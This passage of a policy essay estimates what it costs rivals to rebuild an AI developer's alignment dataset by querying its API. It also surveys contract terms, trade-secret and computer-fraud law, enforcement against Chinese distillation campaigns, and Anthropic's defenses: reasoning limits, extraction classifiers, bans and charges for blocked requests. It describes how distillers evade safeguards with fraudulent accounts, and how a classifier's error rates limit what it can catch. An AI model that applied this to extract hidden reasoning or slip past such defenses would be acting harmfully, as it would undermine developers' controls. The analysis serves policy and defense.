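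The researchers would also have to decide what "equal cost" means. If they let the rival spend as much on queries as the developer spent on the data, they learn whether copying by API is cheaper than doing the original work. If they give the rival the same budget with and without the released file, which is free, they learn what publication would change. The second comparison bears directly on the decision to release. Many papers match the number of training tokens instead, which answers neither question because it ignores what each token cost.

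Each student would then answer new prompts, with separate scores for tone, refusals, honesty and other conduct. The original model doesn't always agree with itself, so the scale should allow for that. If $A$ is how often a student acts as the original did, $A_0$ the same figure for the student with only general training, and $A_{\max}$ the figure for the original model answering a second time, then the share of the gap that the student has closed is

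$$K = \frac{A - A_0}{A_{\max} - A_0}$$

Suppose $A_0$ is 50 percent and $A_{\max}$ is 90 percent. A student that reached 82 percent through queries alone would close 0.80 of the gap, and one that also had the dataset and reached 84 percent would close 0.85, so the dataset would add 0.05.

To have a good chance of distinguishing 82 from 84 percent, the researchers would need between 5,000 and 6,000 prompts for each student, or fewer if they compared the students prompt by prompt. They would have to choose those prompts independently of both the dataset and the queries, so that neither student gained an unfair advantage from having trained on more similar prompts. They should also repeat the test with base models from several companies, since the same data may affect each model differently.

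Anyone could now run a version of this test with Ai2's releases, by training one copy of another company's base model on the conduct records from the Olmo 3 data and a second copy on Olmo 3's answers. The result would be only a rough guide to Claude or GPT, because other companies' models wrote part of Olmo's data and Olmo's character is probably less distinctive than that of an assistant whose developer has spent years shaping it. Anthropic or OpenAI could run the full version internally, using their own secret data and APIs, and publish the scores without releasing the data.

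Researchers could learn more by adding the parts of the dataset one at a time, starting with the prompts, then the example answers, the rejected answers and labels, the rubrics, and any reasoning traces. If the preference pairs added nothing for a rival already querying the model but the traces added a great deal, a developer could publish the pairs and withhold the traces.

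## What it costs to rebuild such a dataset by querying

Nobody has measured what a rival would spend to rebuild an alignment dataset by querying a model through its API, but anyone can estimate it. The model's answers are cheap, especially if the dataset covers only how the model behaves. Most of the expense is in deciding which examples to collect and paying people to judge them.

### Sizes and list prices

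Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output from Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model for technical work, at $40 per million tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20, and Anthropic halves its prices for batched requests that can wait for an answer. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists OpenAI's leading model at $40 as well. Open models are much cheaper. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a price page from the hosting company Doubleword, lists $1.98 per million output tokens for batches that can wait up to 24 hours.

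At $40 per million tokens, generating Tülu 3's 500 million tokens would cost $20,000. The other figures below are calculated the same way. The sizes of Alpaca, Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 are Lambert's approximations, and the size of Olmo 3's SFT set comes from Interconnects. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give the totals for SmolTalk2, another open collection, and for all of Olmo 3's post-training.

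| Dataset | Tokens | Fable 5.2 ($40) | Opus 5.5 in batches ($10) | DeepSeek V4 Pro in batches ($1.98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ethical-advice set | 3 million | $120 | $30 | $6 |
| Alpaca | 10 million | $400 | $100 | $20 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 500 million | $20,000 | $5,000 | $990 |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 10 billion | $400,000 | $100,000 | $19,800 |
| Olmo 3 SFT | 20 billion | $800,000 | $200,000 | $39,600 |
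| SmolTalk2 | 37.5 billion | $1.5 million | $375,000 | $74,250 |
| Olmo 3, all post-training | 45 billion | $1.8 million | $450,000 | $89,100 |

Collecting a dataset the size of Alpaca's from one of today's best models would cost about as much as Alpaca's did in 2023, when the answers came from a far weaker model.

The larger datasets cost more mainly because their records are longer. OpenThoughts 3 has only slightly more examples than Tülu 3, but its examples average about 8,300 tokens, compared with 500, because they include the teacher's reasoning. A rival couldn't buy that reasoning from Claude, because Claude's raw reasoning is hidden. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers still pay the output rate for it, and they can't turn reasoning off on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. So the bottom rows are realistic prices for copying an open model, but not Claude.

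### Adjusting the bill

A fuller estimate has to include the prompts, the hidden reasoning and the answers a rival throws away. Let $N$ be the number of records the rival wants to end up with, $k$ the share of answers it keeps, and $d$ the batch multiplier, which is 0.5 for a half-price batch and 1 otherwise. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the prices per token, and $t_{\text{in}}$, $t_{\text{ans}}$ and $t_{\text{hid}}$ the average lengths of the prompt, the answer and the hidden reasoning. The cost is

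$$C=\frac{N\,d}{k}\Big[p_{\text{in}}\,t_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{out}}\,\big(t_{\text{ans}}+t_{\text{hid}}\big)\Big]$$

The steps below apply the formula to a dataset the size of Tülu 3, with a million answers of 500 tokens each. The prompt length, the amount of reasoning and the share discarded are assumptions.

| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| Answers from Fable 5.2 | $20,000 |
| Add prompts of 200 tokens at $8 per million | $21,600 |
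| Add hidden reasoning as long as the answers | $41,600 |
| Discard half the answers | $83,200 |
| Send everything in batches | $41,600 |
| Use Opus 5.5 instead | $20,800 |
| Use DeepSeek V4 Pro instead | $4,200 |

The adjustments largely cancel out. The adjustment for hidden reasoning is the least certain, because Claude may skip reasoning on an easy question and write thousands of words of it on a hard one. A rival can reduce the amount of reasoning by asking for less effort.

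Prompts add more to the cost for agents, which resend the conversation at every step. In the earlier example of 50 steps of 500 tokens each, the 25,000 tokens Claude writes cost $1 on Fable 5.2, and resending earlier text adds 612,500 input tokens, which cost another $4.90. These figures ignore hidden reasoning and the results that tools return. Anthropic lets customers store repeated text and reuse it at a fortieth of this model's normal input price, which cuts the $4.90 to about $0.36, including the storage charge. With that discount, 200 such sessions, as many as Yang and colleagues used to move Qwen's tool habits toward Claude's, would cost about $270.

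Using a cheaper teacher model saves the most money, but a rival copying Claude's conduct would need that teacher to be a Claude model too. Haiku 5.5 costs $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, one-eightieth of Fable's price. It presumably shares much of Fable's manner, and answering a question about warfarin sensibly doesn't require the Anthropic model that is best at math. It is less certain to handle difficult ethical cases the way Fable does.

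Prices are also falling. Opus 4.1 still costs $75 per million output tokens, nearly four times as much as Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* puts that model's price 20% below its predecessor's. If a developer keeps its data secret to make copying expensive, its own price cuts work against that goal.

### A set confined to conduct

Most of the records in these large collections teach skills. Research datasets for safety training give a better idea of how many records a conduct set might need:

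- *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used 1,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and collected 2,000 harmful prompts for reinforcement learning.
- *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used 10,000 records in its main fine-tuning mix, half on safety and half on general requests.
- *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a much larger public collection, WildJailbreak. It has 82,728 harmful requests in disguise, each paired with a refusal, and 78,710 harmless prompts that look like attacks. The harmless ones help teach a model not to refuse too much.

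These sets are mostly about refusals, so a full conduct set would also need examples of honesty, tone and difficult advice. This estimate is for 200,000 records, somewhat more than those two parts of WildJailbreak combined, each with a 150-token prompt and a 600-token answer. If the hidden reasoning is as long as the answer, and the rival uses batches and keeps half of what it collects, each record it keeps costs 4.9 cents on Fable 5.2 and the whole set costs $9,840. A set of 10,000 records would cost about $490. Adding 30 million tokens of short stories, the size of Anthropic's own collection, would cost another $1,200 at full price.

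Even if the estimate is several times too low and the real cost is $50,000, that is little for a company that trains language models. However, Anthropic automatically passes many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to Opus models, so on those subjects a rival would partly be copying a different model.

### What the bill leaves out

Having a model write the prompts adds little to the cost. At 150 tokens each, 200,000 prompts come to 30 million tokens, or $1,200 at Fable's price. Simple filtering costs even less. Haiku 5.5 could read all 200,000 finished records for $15 and mark the bad ones for a few dollars more.

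Human preference labels cost much more than a model's. Lambert estimates that a human label costs between $1 and more than $10, and a model's less than a cent. At those prices, human labels for the 378,000 preference pairs that Barbero and colleagues counted in OLMo 2's training data would cost from $378,000 to about $3.8 million or more, while a model could supply them for under $3,800.

A developer who had paid people for such labels would be giving away something expensive, but a rival can have the finished model judge new pairs for less than a cent each. If imperfect agreement doubles the number of pairs the rival needs, replacing each original label still costs less than two cents. Lambert cautions that a model's labels are less noisy than people's but more biased, and that those biases carry into the data. He also reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as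 a substantial advantage over competitors, though he suspects some of it may come from their prompts.

Failed experiments can cost more than the final dataset. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) generated 31,600 examples for each strategy they tested and trained a model on them. If all of their 1,000 or more experiments had needed fresh examples, they would have generated at least 31.6 million, 26 times the size of the final dataset. At the final dataset's average example length and DeepSeek V4 Pro's batch price, those examples would cost about $520,000, compared with $19,800 for the final dataset. This is a high estimate for the examples because some experiments could reuse answers, but it leaves out the cost of training more than 1,000 models.

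A conduct dataset should need a smaller search. One hundred trials of 10,000 records each would cost about $49,000 at 4.9 cents per record, and less if the trials reused answers. The researchers' time would probably cost more. Two people working for six months might cost $300,000, assuming each costs an employer $300,000 per year.

The rival also has to train its model. *Olmo 3* gives enough detail to estimate some of this cost, assuming a rate of $2 per hour for each Nvidia H100 chip. For supervised fine-tuning, Ai2 tried four settings at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, for a total of about $74,000. It later continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 chips, which cost about $226,000. Post-training before that extension took about nine days, and renting Ai2's full cluster of 1,024 chips for that time would have cost around $440,000.

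A rival pays for that computing power whether it downloads the dataset or rebuilds it. A released dataset would spare it most of the other costs:

| Expense | Estimate for a conduct set | Would release spare the rival this? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and filtering | About $11,000 | Yes |
| Human labels for 20,000 pairs | $20,000 to $200,000 or more | Yes, but only for the developer's own answers |
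| 100 trial datasets | Up to $49,000 | Mostly, if the same mixture suits the rival's base model |
| Two researchers for six months | $300,000 | Partly, since they must still test the result |
| Computing power for RL | $226,000 for the extra Olmo 3 run | No |

The savings range from about $11,000, for a rival content with model-written data and a published recipe, to about $460,000, for one that would otherwise have paid $5 a label and repeated the whole search. The higher figure overstates the savings for most rivals, who can see the behavior they want in the finished model and so don't need to repeat the whole search. But it is a reasonable estimate of what the developer might have spent, and of what another company would save if it wanted to reach the same standard without copying.

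### Who the rival is

The same saving can be trivial for a large rival and decisive for a small one. The yearly post-training budgets below are invented round numbers that only illustrate the scale.

| Rival | Assumed budget | Saving of $11,000 | Saving of $460,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | $100 million | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Start-up | $2 million | 0.6% | 23% |
| University group | $50,000 | 22% | More than nine times the budget |

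The cost of querying hardly matters to a large laboratory. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months, and a company that can do that can afford 200,000 answers about conduct. The time saved might matter more. If choosing good examples takes six months and a released file cuts that to one, the company could release a better-behaved model sooner. But a laboratory this size has other people working on the rest of the model in the meantime, so the file would bring the release forward only if the work on conduct was delaying it.

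A start-up is the rival a developer has most reason to worry about. It competes for the same customers, and $460,000 would pay for a large part of its year's work. As Lambert points out in Interconnects, it can also buy answers in small amounts, whereas its own cluster would require a large commitment in advance. However, a start-up can download an open model that has already been post-trained to refuse requests and be polite, and spend its money on the product. Since that model is free, the dataset is worth only what customers would pay for Claude's particular behavior over a decent general standard. They might pay a lot for it in an assistant that gives medical advice, but almost nothing in one that writes code.

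University groups stand to gain the most from a published dataset. Guha and colleagues call the search for good training data "prohibitively expensive for many researchers". Even Ai2 needed outside help with Olmo 3's synthetic data because, as Lambert wrote, it didn't have the chips "or really the cash". A university group with $50,000 could rebuild the answers in a conduct set but couldn't pay for the human labels or the search for good data, so a published dataset would let it do work it otherwise couldn't.

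Such a group seldom takes customers from Anthropic or OpenAI directly, but it could do so indirectly by training a good model on the released data and putting it online for companies to use. A license forbidding commercial use, like Alpaca's, would discourage businesses that respect it. Those that don't could download the dataset themselves, so the university's model would save them only the cost of training.

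## Whether contracts and technical defenses close off querying

The cost estimates above assume that a rival can keep buying a model's answers. If contracts, courts or technical defenses could stop that, a released dataset would be worth far more to the rival. By late 2026 developers had made hidden reasoning much harder to collect, but they still sold ordinary answers, which show most of a model's behavior.

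### What the terms forbid

OpenAI has banned this kind of copying since about the time the first imitations of ChatGPT appeared. Its March 2023 terms forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2023). Its later services agreement keeps the rule but allows for a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently an older text, lists two exceptions. Customers may use output to train a model that sorts or classifies data, as long as they don't distribute or sell the model, and they may use output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service.

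Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are broader than OpenAI's terms. They forbid using Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. On a plain reading, this would bar a rival from having Claude write the software for a competing chatbot, even if the rival never trains on Claude's text. Customers also may not help anyone else try. Google's terms for Gemini are closer to OpenAI's, since they mainly concern competing models. When Vincent, who writes about AI training data, compared the three companies' terms in January 2025, all three barred customers from using output to compete with the provider.

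These clauses apply whatever the answers are about. A company that trains its chatbot on 10,000 of Claude's replies to ethical dilemmas breaks Anthropic's terms, just as it would by training on code Claude wrote. But the clauses do depend on competition, and a university group that copies Claude's manner for a research paper may not be competing with anyone. Toner told the Senate that outside researchers commonly distill the major companies' models, and that people largely see this as legitimate within limits.

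Anthropic's contract entitles it to little money if a customer breaks the rule. It excludes lost profits and limits either side's damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Read literally, the limit means that a rival who spent the estimated $9,840 on 200,000 records about conduct, and bought nothing else that year, would owe at most another $9,840. The limit applies only as far as the law allows, so an arbitrator might set it aside for a customer who lied about its identity. Anthropic can also suspend the account or seek an order requiring the customer to stop. The older OpenAI text has a similar limit, but it doesn't apply to willful misconduct, which would probably include deliberate copying.

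Both contracts send most disputes to arbitration, which usually leaves little public record. The companies may therefore have brought claims against more customers than outsiders know about.

### What the law can reach

A contract binds only those who accept it, and customers can pass a model's answers on to people who haven't. OpenAI and Anthropic both give customers ownership of the output. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that a user can therefore publish the output under an open license, and that OpenAI's restrictions don't bind the next person who uses it. Hartford develops models and isn't a lawyer, but the argument fits what has happened. Vicuna's makers trained on conversations that other people had posted, and SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from vendors. Anthropic could act against a customer who knowingly sold transcripts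 to a competitor, but its terms don't bind a buyer who never accepted them.

To take legal action against the buyer, a developer needs a right that doesn't depend on a contract. Sokhansanj considers several such rights and finds most weak. Copyright protects AI-written text only where a person contributed enough of the authorship, and Anthropic's terms give customers the company's rights in the output, "if any". Patents are also weak protection, because a distiller doesn't copy a patented method just by training on a model's answers.

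The outcome under trade-secret law is less certain, even though ordinary answers are hardly secret. The developer's best argument is that a rival with thousands of coordinated accounts learns more than any normal customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed against a defendant accused of collecting insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. Each quote was public, but the value lay in having so many of them, as it does with model answers in distillation. Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling extends to AI models, because the quotes came from a proprietary database and the dispute also involved copied software code. A more recent lawsuit claimed that jailbreaking a model had misappropriated trade secrets, but the parties settled before the court ruled on that claim.

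Part of this analysis is out of date. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they could. By the end of September, Anthropic had described campaigns that extracted it, and OpenAI had described attempts to do so. A trade-secret claim over reasoning traces now looks stronger than one over answers, although no court seems to have ruled on either.

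Sokhansanj prefers to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the act. But a company that returns under a false identity after a developer has cut it off may be getting around an access control, which is closer to what the act forbids. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who used others' credentials to take protected records from a public state website.

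The table below shows how each claim might fare. Its last two rows apply the same reasoning to alignment datasets, which Sokhansanj doesn't discuss.

| What the rival does | Contract | Copyright | Trade secrets | Computer-fraud law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys answers under its own name | Yes | Doubtful | Weak | Generally no |
| Obtains other customers' conversations | Generally no | Doubtful | Weak | Generally no |
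| Returns with false accounts after a ban | Yes | Doubtful | Weak for answers, stronger for hidden reasoning | Possibly |
| Hacks into a company and takes an unpublished dataset | Generally no | Only for what people wrote or arranged | Strong | Yes |
| Downloads a published dataset | Only if it accepted a license | Only for what people wrote or arranged | None | No |

The law protects a secret dataset much better than it protects answers, so a developer who publishes gives up a real legal advantage.

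### Enforcement so far

For several years the bans had little visible effect. Lambert writes in Interconnects that they had "largely gone unenforced", and that before the recent action against Chinese companies, a developer had restricted corporate accounts in only one prominent case. Open-source developers used to worry a lot about losing access. Lambert thinks most start-ups and smaller research groups have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent.

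Elon Musk came close to confirming this in court in 2026, during his case against OpenAI. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies." The lawyer asked whether that meant yes, and Musk said "Partly." The exchange doesn't show how much xAI distilled, or whether doing so affected its models' conduct as well as their skill. But xAI is a large American competitor that OpenAI could easily sue in American courts, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have sued it over distillation.

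Embarrassment may be one reason for the restraint. Vincent points out that the companies claim a right to train on almost anything they can get, while denying competitors the right to train on the companies' own model outputs. A company that enforced its terms against a sympathetic rival would draw attention to that double standard. Musk made a similar complaint in February 2026, calling Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

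Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which quotes Musk's remark, replies that the Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, which is different from collecting text off the open web. It adds that copyright owners can sue American AI companies in American courts, and that the US government has its own interest in keeping advanced capabilities out of Chinese military systems, however American companies got their training data.

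This is a good defense of government action against fraud, but it doesn't help much against a start-up in California that pays for Claude under its own name. Anthropic could answer that the start-up agreed to its terms, whereas most people who write web pages never made an agreement with Anthropic. But many websites have terms too, and Just Security concedes that AI companies may often have broken them.

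Some companies refrain from distilling rival models. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, relays a report from The Information that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its researchers to do so. By August 2026, Anthropic had not accused ByteDance of distillation, and several smaller Chinese companies that it had accused had better models than ByteDance. This is only weak evidence that distillation put them ahead, since the companies also differ in staff, chips and priorities. According to press reports in December 2023, ByteDance had used OpenAI's models to develop its own, so the ban may have come late that year or taken time to work.

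A released dataset would be most useful to a rival that obeys such a ban, because that rival makes no queries. But a company careful enough to respect OpenAI's terms would probably also respect a license that barred competitors from training on the data.

### The US government's response

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, Kratsios also wrote that distillation can remove guardrails that keep a model's output "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". So the memo was partly about how distilled models behave, although it was mainly about capability.

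Kratsios promised to share information about the campaigns with companies, help them coordinate, help develop good defensive practices, and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent a formal complaint to Beijing, whose embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called Kratsios's plan reasonable but unlikely to stop Chinese laboratories, and compared it with the measures that had failed to stop two decades of intellectual-property theft. Uren thought limits on chip exports would do more.

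Sokhansanj notes that, in the memo, Kratsios described the legitimate use of distillation as a "vital part" of making open models.

In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would go further by authorizing sanctions. Sokhansanj was still discussing it as a proposal in July. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions and be added to the Entity List, Stan reports. The list names foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American technology.

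Just Security recommends starting with that list for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If the companies didn't stop, the government would next bar American cloud providers from renting them computing power for training, and finally impose full sanctions. Just Security argues that private defenses only raise the cost of copying a little, because companies that succeed face no real penalty.

Zhipu's case suggests that a listing alone may not change much. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military, but Anthropic still accused it of 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in the summer of 2026, so the listing didn't cut off its access. The case isn't a fair test of deterrence, because Zhipu had no reason to think that avoiding Claude would get it off the list.

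Broad rules could also do harm within the United States. Lambert worries in Interconnects that Congress might make Chinese open models too risky for American academics and small companies to use, even without banning them, when building replacements would take at least six months. Sokhansanj proposes that the government pursue false accounts and share information about them, without creating a new property right in a model's output. Under that approach, a domestic company that bought a few hundred thousand answers under its own name would face little more risk than it does now. Thompson's proposed law against anti-distillation terms would remove the company's contractual risk.

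### Anthropic's defenses

Anthropic seems to doubt that its contract is enough. In June 2026 it announced that it would enforce its ban on developing competing models by quietly making Claude less effective for customers who used it for that work. Relying on the terms alone, it said, would favor "the actors most willing to violate these terms" (quoted in Willison 2026). It expected the change to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Willison believed that Anthropic had never before announced interventions that users couldn't see. Anthropic described its measures against distillation, by contrast, as visible.

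Those measures grew after the campaigns earlier in the year. An article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 许 (2026), *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes the system that Anthropic presented in October. It has three parts:

1. *Limits on hidden reasoning.* Anthropic restricts how accounts can reuse Claude's coded reasoning and which models and accounts can read it.
2. *Classifiers.* Separate models look for attempts to extract the reasoning and block them. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests they wrongly flag, below 0.1 percent.
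3. *Costs for repeated attempts.* Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests when the safeguard involved has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of an attack.

Anthropic summarized the effect as a 90 to 99 percent fall in the data harvested by distillers. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes a narrower claim, that "the number of reasoning tokens" has fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. The difference matters for anyone copying a model's behavior, because a distiller could lose 99 percent of the reasoning it used to get and still collect as many answers as before, unless Anthropic also closed its accounts.

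Even the narrower figure needs some caution, because Anthropic itself measured the fall, described the evidence as early, and can count only the extraction it detects. If a distiller switched to a method that Anthropic didn't recognize, the count would fall even though the distiller was still getting the data.

If, generously, the same fall applied to whole exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges over three months would shrink to between 1.5 million and 15 million. A rival that discarded half of what it collected would need 400,000 exchanges to get the 200,000 conduct records estimated earlier. Alibaba would still have about 4 to 38 times that number, though it would have to use some of them for conduct instead of coding.

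Anthropic can block attempts to extract reasoning because ordinary customers seldom make requests that look like them. Blocking the collection of ordinary advice would be much harder. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that come from copiers, $d$ the share of those that a classifier catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate. Of all the requests it blocks, the share that really came from copiers is

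$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Assume, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 comes from a copier and that the classifier catches half of those. If $f$ is 0.1 percent, the classifier would block about 20 innocent requests for each one from a copier. A real classifier for conduct would probably do worse, because a copier's question about warfarin can be identical to a worried son's. Anthropic would have to rely on other signs, such as payment details or the volume of an account's requests, and a copier who collects little data leaves fewer of them.

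### What the defenses cost customers

Protecting the reasoning already places some limits on honest customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation that contains Claude's coded reasoning. The rule covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse from them.

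Many legitimate programs edit earlier text, for example to shorten a long conversation. Their developers now get an error unless they change the program or use one of Anthropic's own tools for such edits. They can also tell the API to drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may then produce significantly more output, which the customer pays for. On several models, a customer who moves a conversation to an unlinked account also loses the reasoning.

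A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent affects agents more than people who ask single questions. If the classifier wrongly blocked one request in 1,000 at random, about one in 20 agent sessions of 50 steps would be blocked at least once. Real errors probably cluster, so most customers would never see one, while a few would see many and also pay for the blocked requests.

Anthropic gives up income too. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic and considers the lost revenue meaningful. The amount depends greatly on the kind of token. At Fable 5.2's prices, a trillion output tokens would bring in $40 million, but a trillion tokens of reused stored input would bring in only $200,000. Anthropic acknowledged that distillers are paying customers and that doing nothing would be easier. It urged other developers to build similar defenses, since distillers could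 otherwise move to a less protected model.

### Which rival a defense is meant to stop

A reported fall in harvested data doesn't show how many rivals still get enough to copy a model. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim about a defense means little unless the people making it specify the attacker. They describe an attacker by how many queries it can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it send and receive. In their case study of one defense, the verdict on whether it worked changed with these assumptions. They warn that companies and policymakers who rely on a vaguer claim may feel safer than they are.

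By this standard, Anthropic's defenses may be strong against a company that wants billions of tokens of reasoning about code, but weak against one that wants a few hundred thousand ordinary answers. The October figures are about the first kind of company, and nobody has published a comparable test for one seeking ordinary answers.

Libon and colleagues count prompts separately from queries because good prompts are costly to produce in large numbers. Account bans and usage limits reduce a rival's queries, and hiding the model's reasoning reduces what each query returns, but neither takes away the rival's prompts, and a released alignment dataset would supply more. If better defenses left a rival with only 50,000 queries, it would gain a good deal from knowing which 50,000 questions the developer had found worth training on. With no queries, the rival would need another model to answer the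 prompts. The prompts would then be less useful, and the dataset's own example answers would matter most.

### A license without an account

A developer that publishes a dataset can attach a license, such as one that allows research but forbids training a competing product. The license would share some weaknesses with the terms of service. It would rest partly on copyright, which is doubtful for records that a model wrote, and partly on a contract with whoever accepted it. The developer could make people give their names and agree to conditions before downloading. Meta did this with LLaMA in 2023, and copies were circulating online within about a week. Once copies circulate, the developer can't cut off access by suspending an account.

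How much this loss of control matters depends on the rival and on what the file contains. A company that follows the rules would obey the license, much as ByteDance reportedly chose not to distill. A company willing to buy Claude's answers through resellers would ignore it, but can already get most of the behavior the file would teach. Developers would lose the most control by releasing raw reasoning traces, which their account restrictions now protect best. If they left the traces out, they would mainly give up the power to ban people for collecting ordinary answers, which they have seldom managed to do at small scale.
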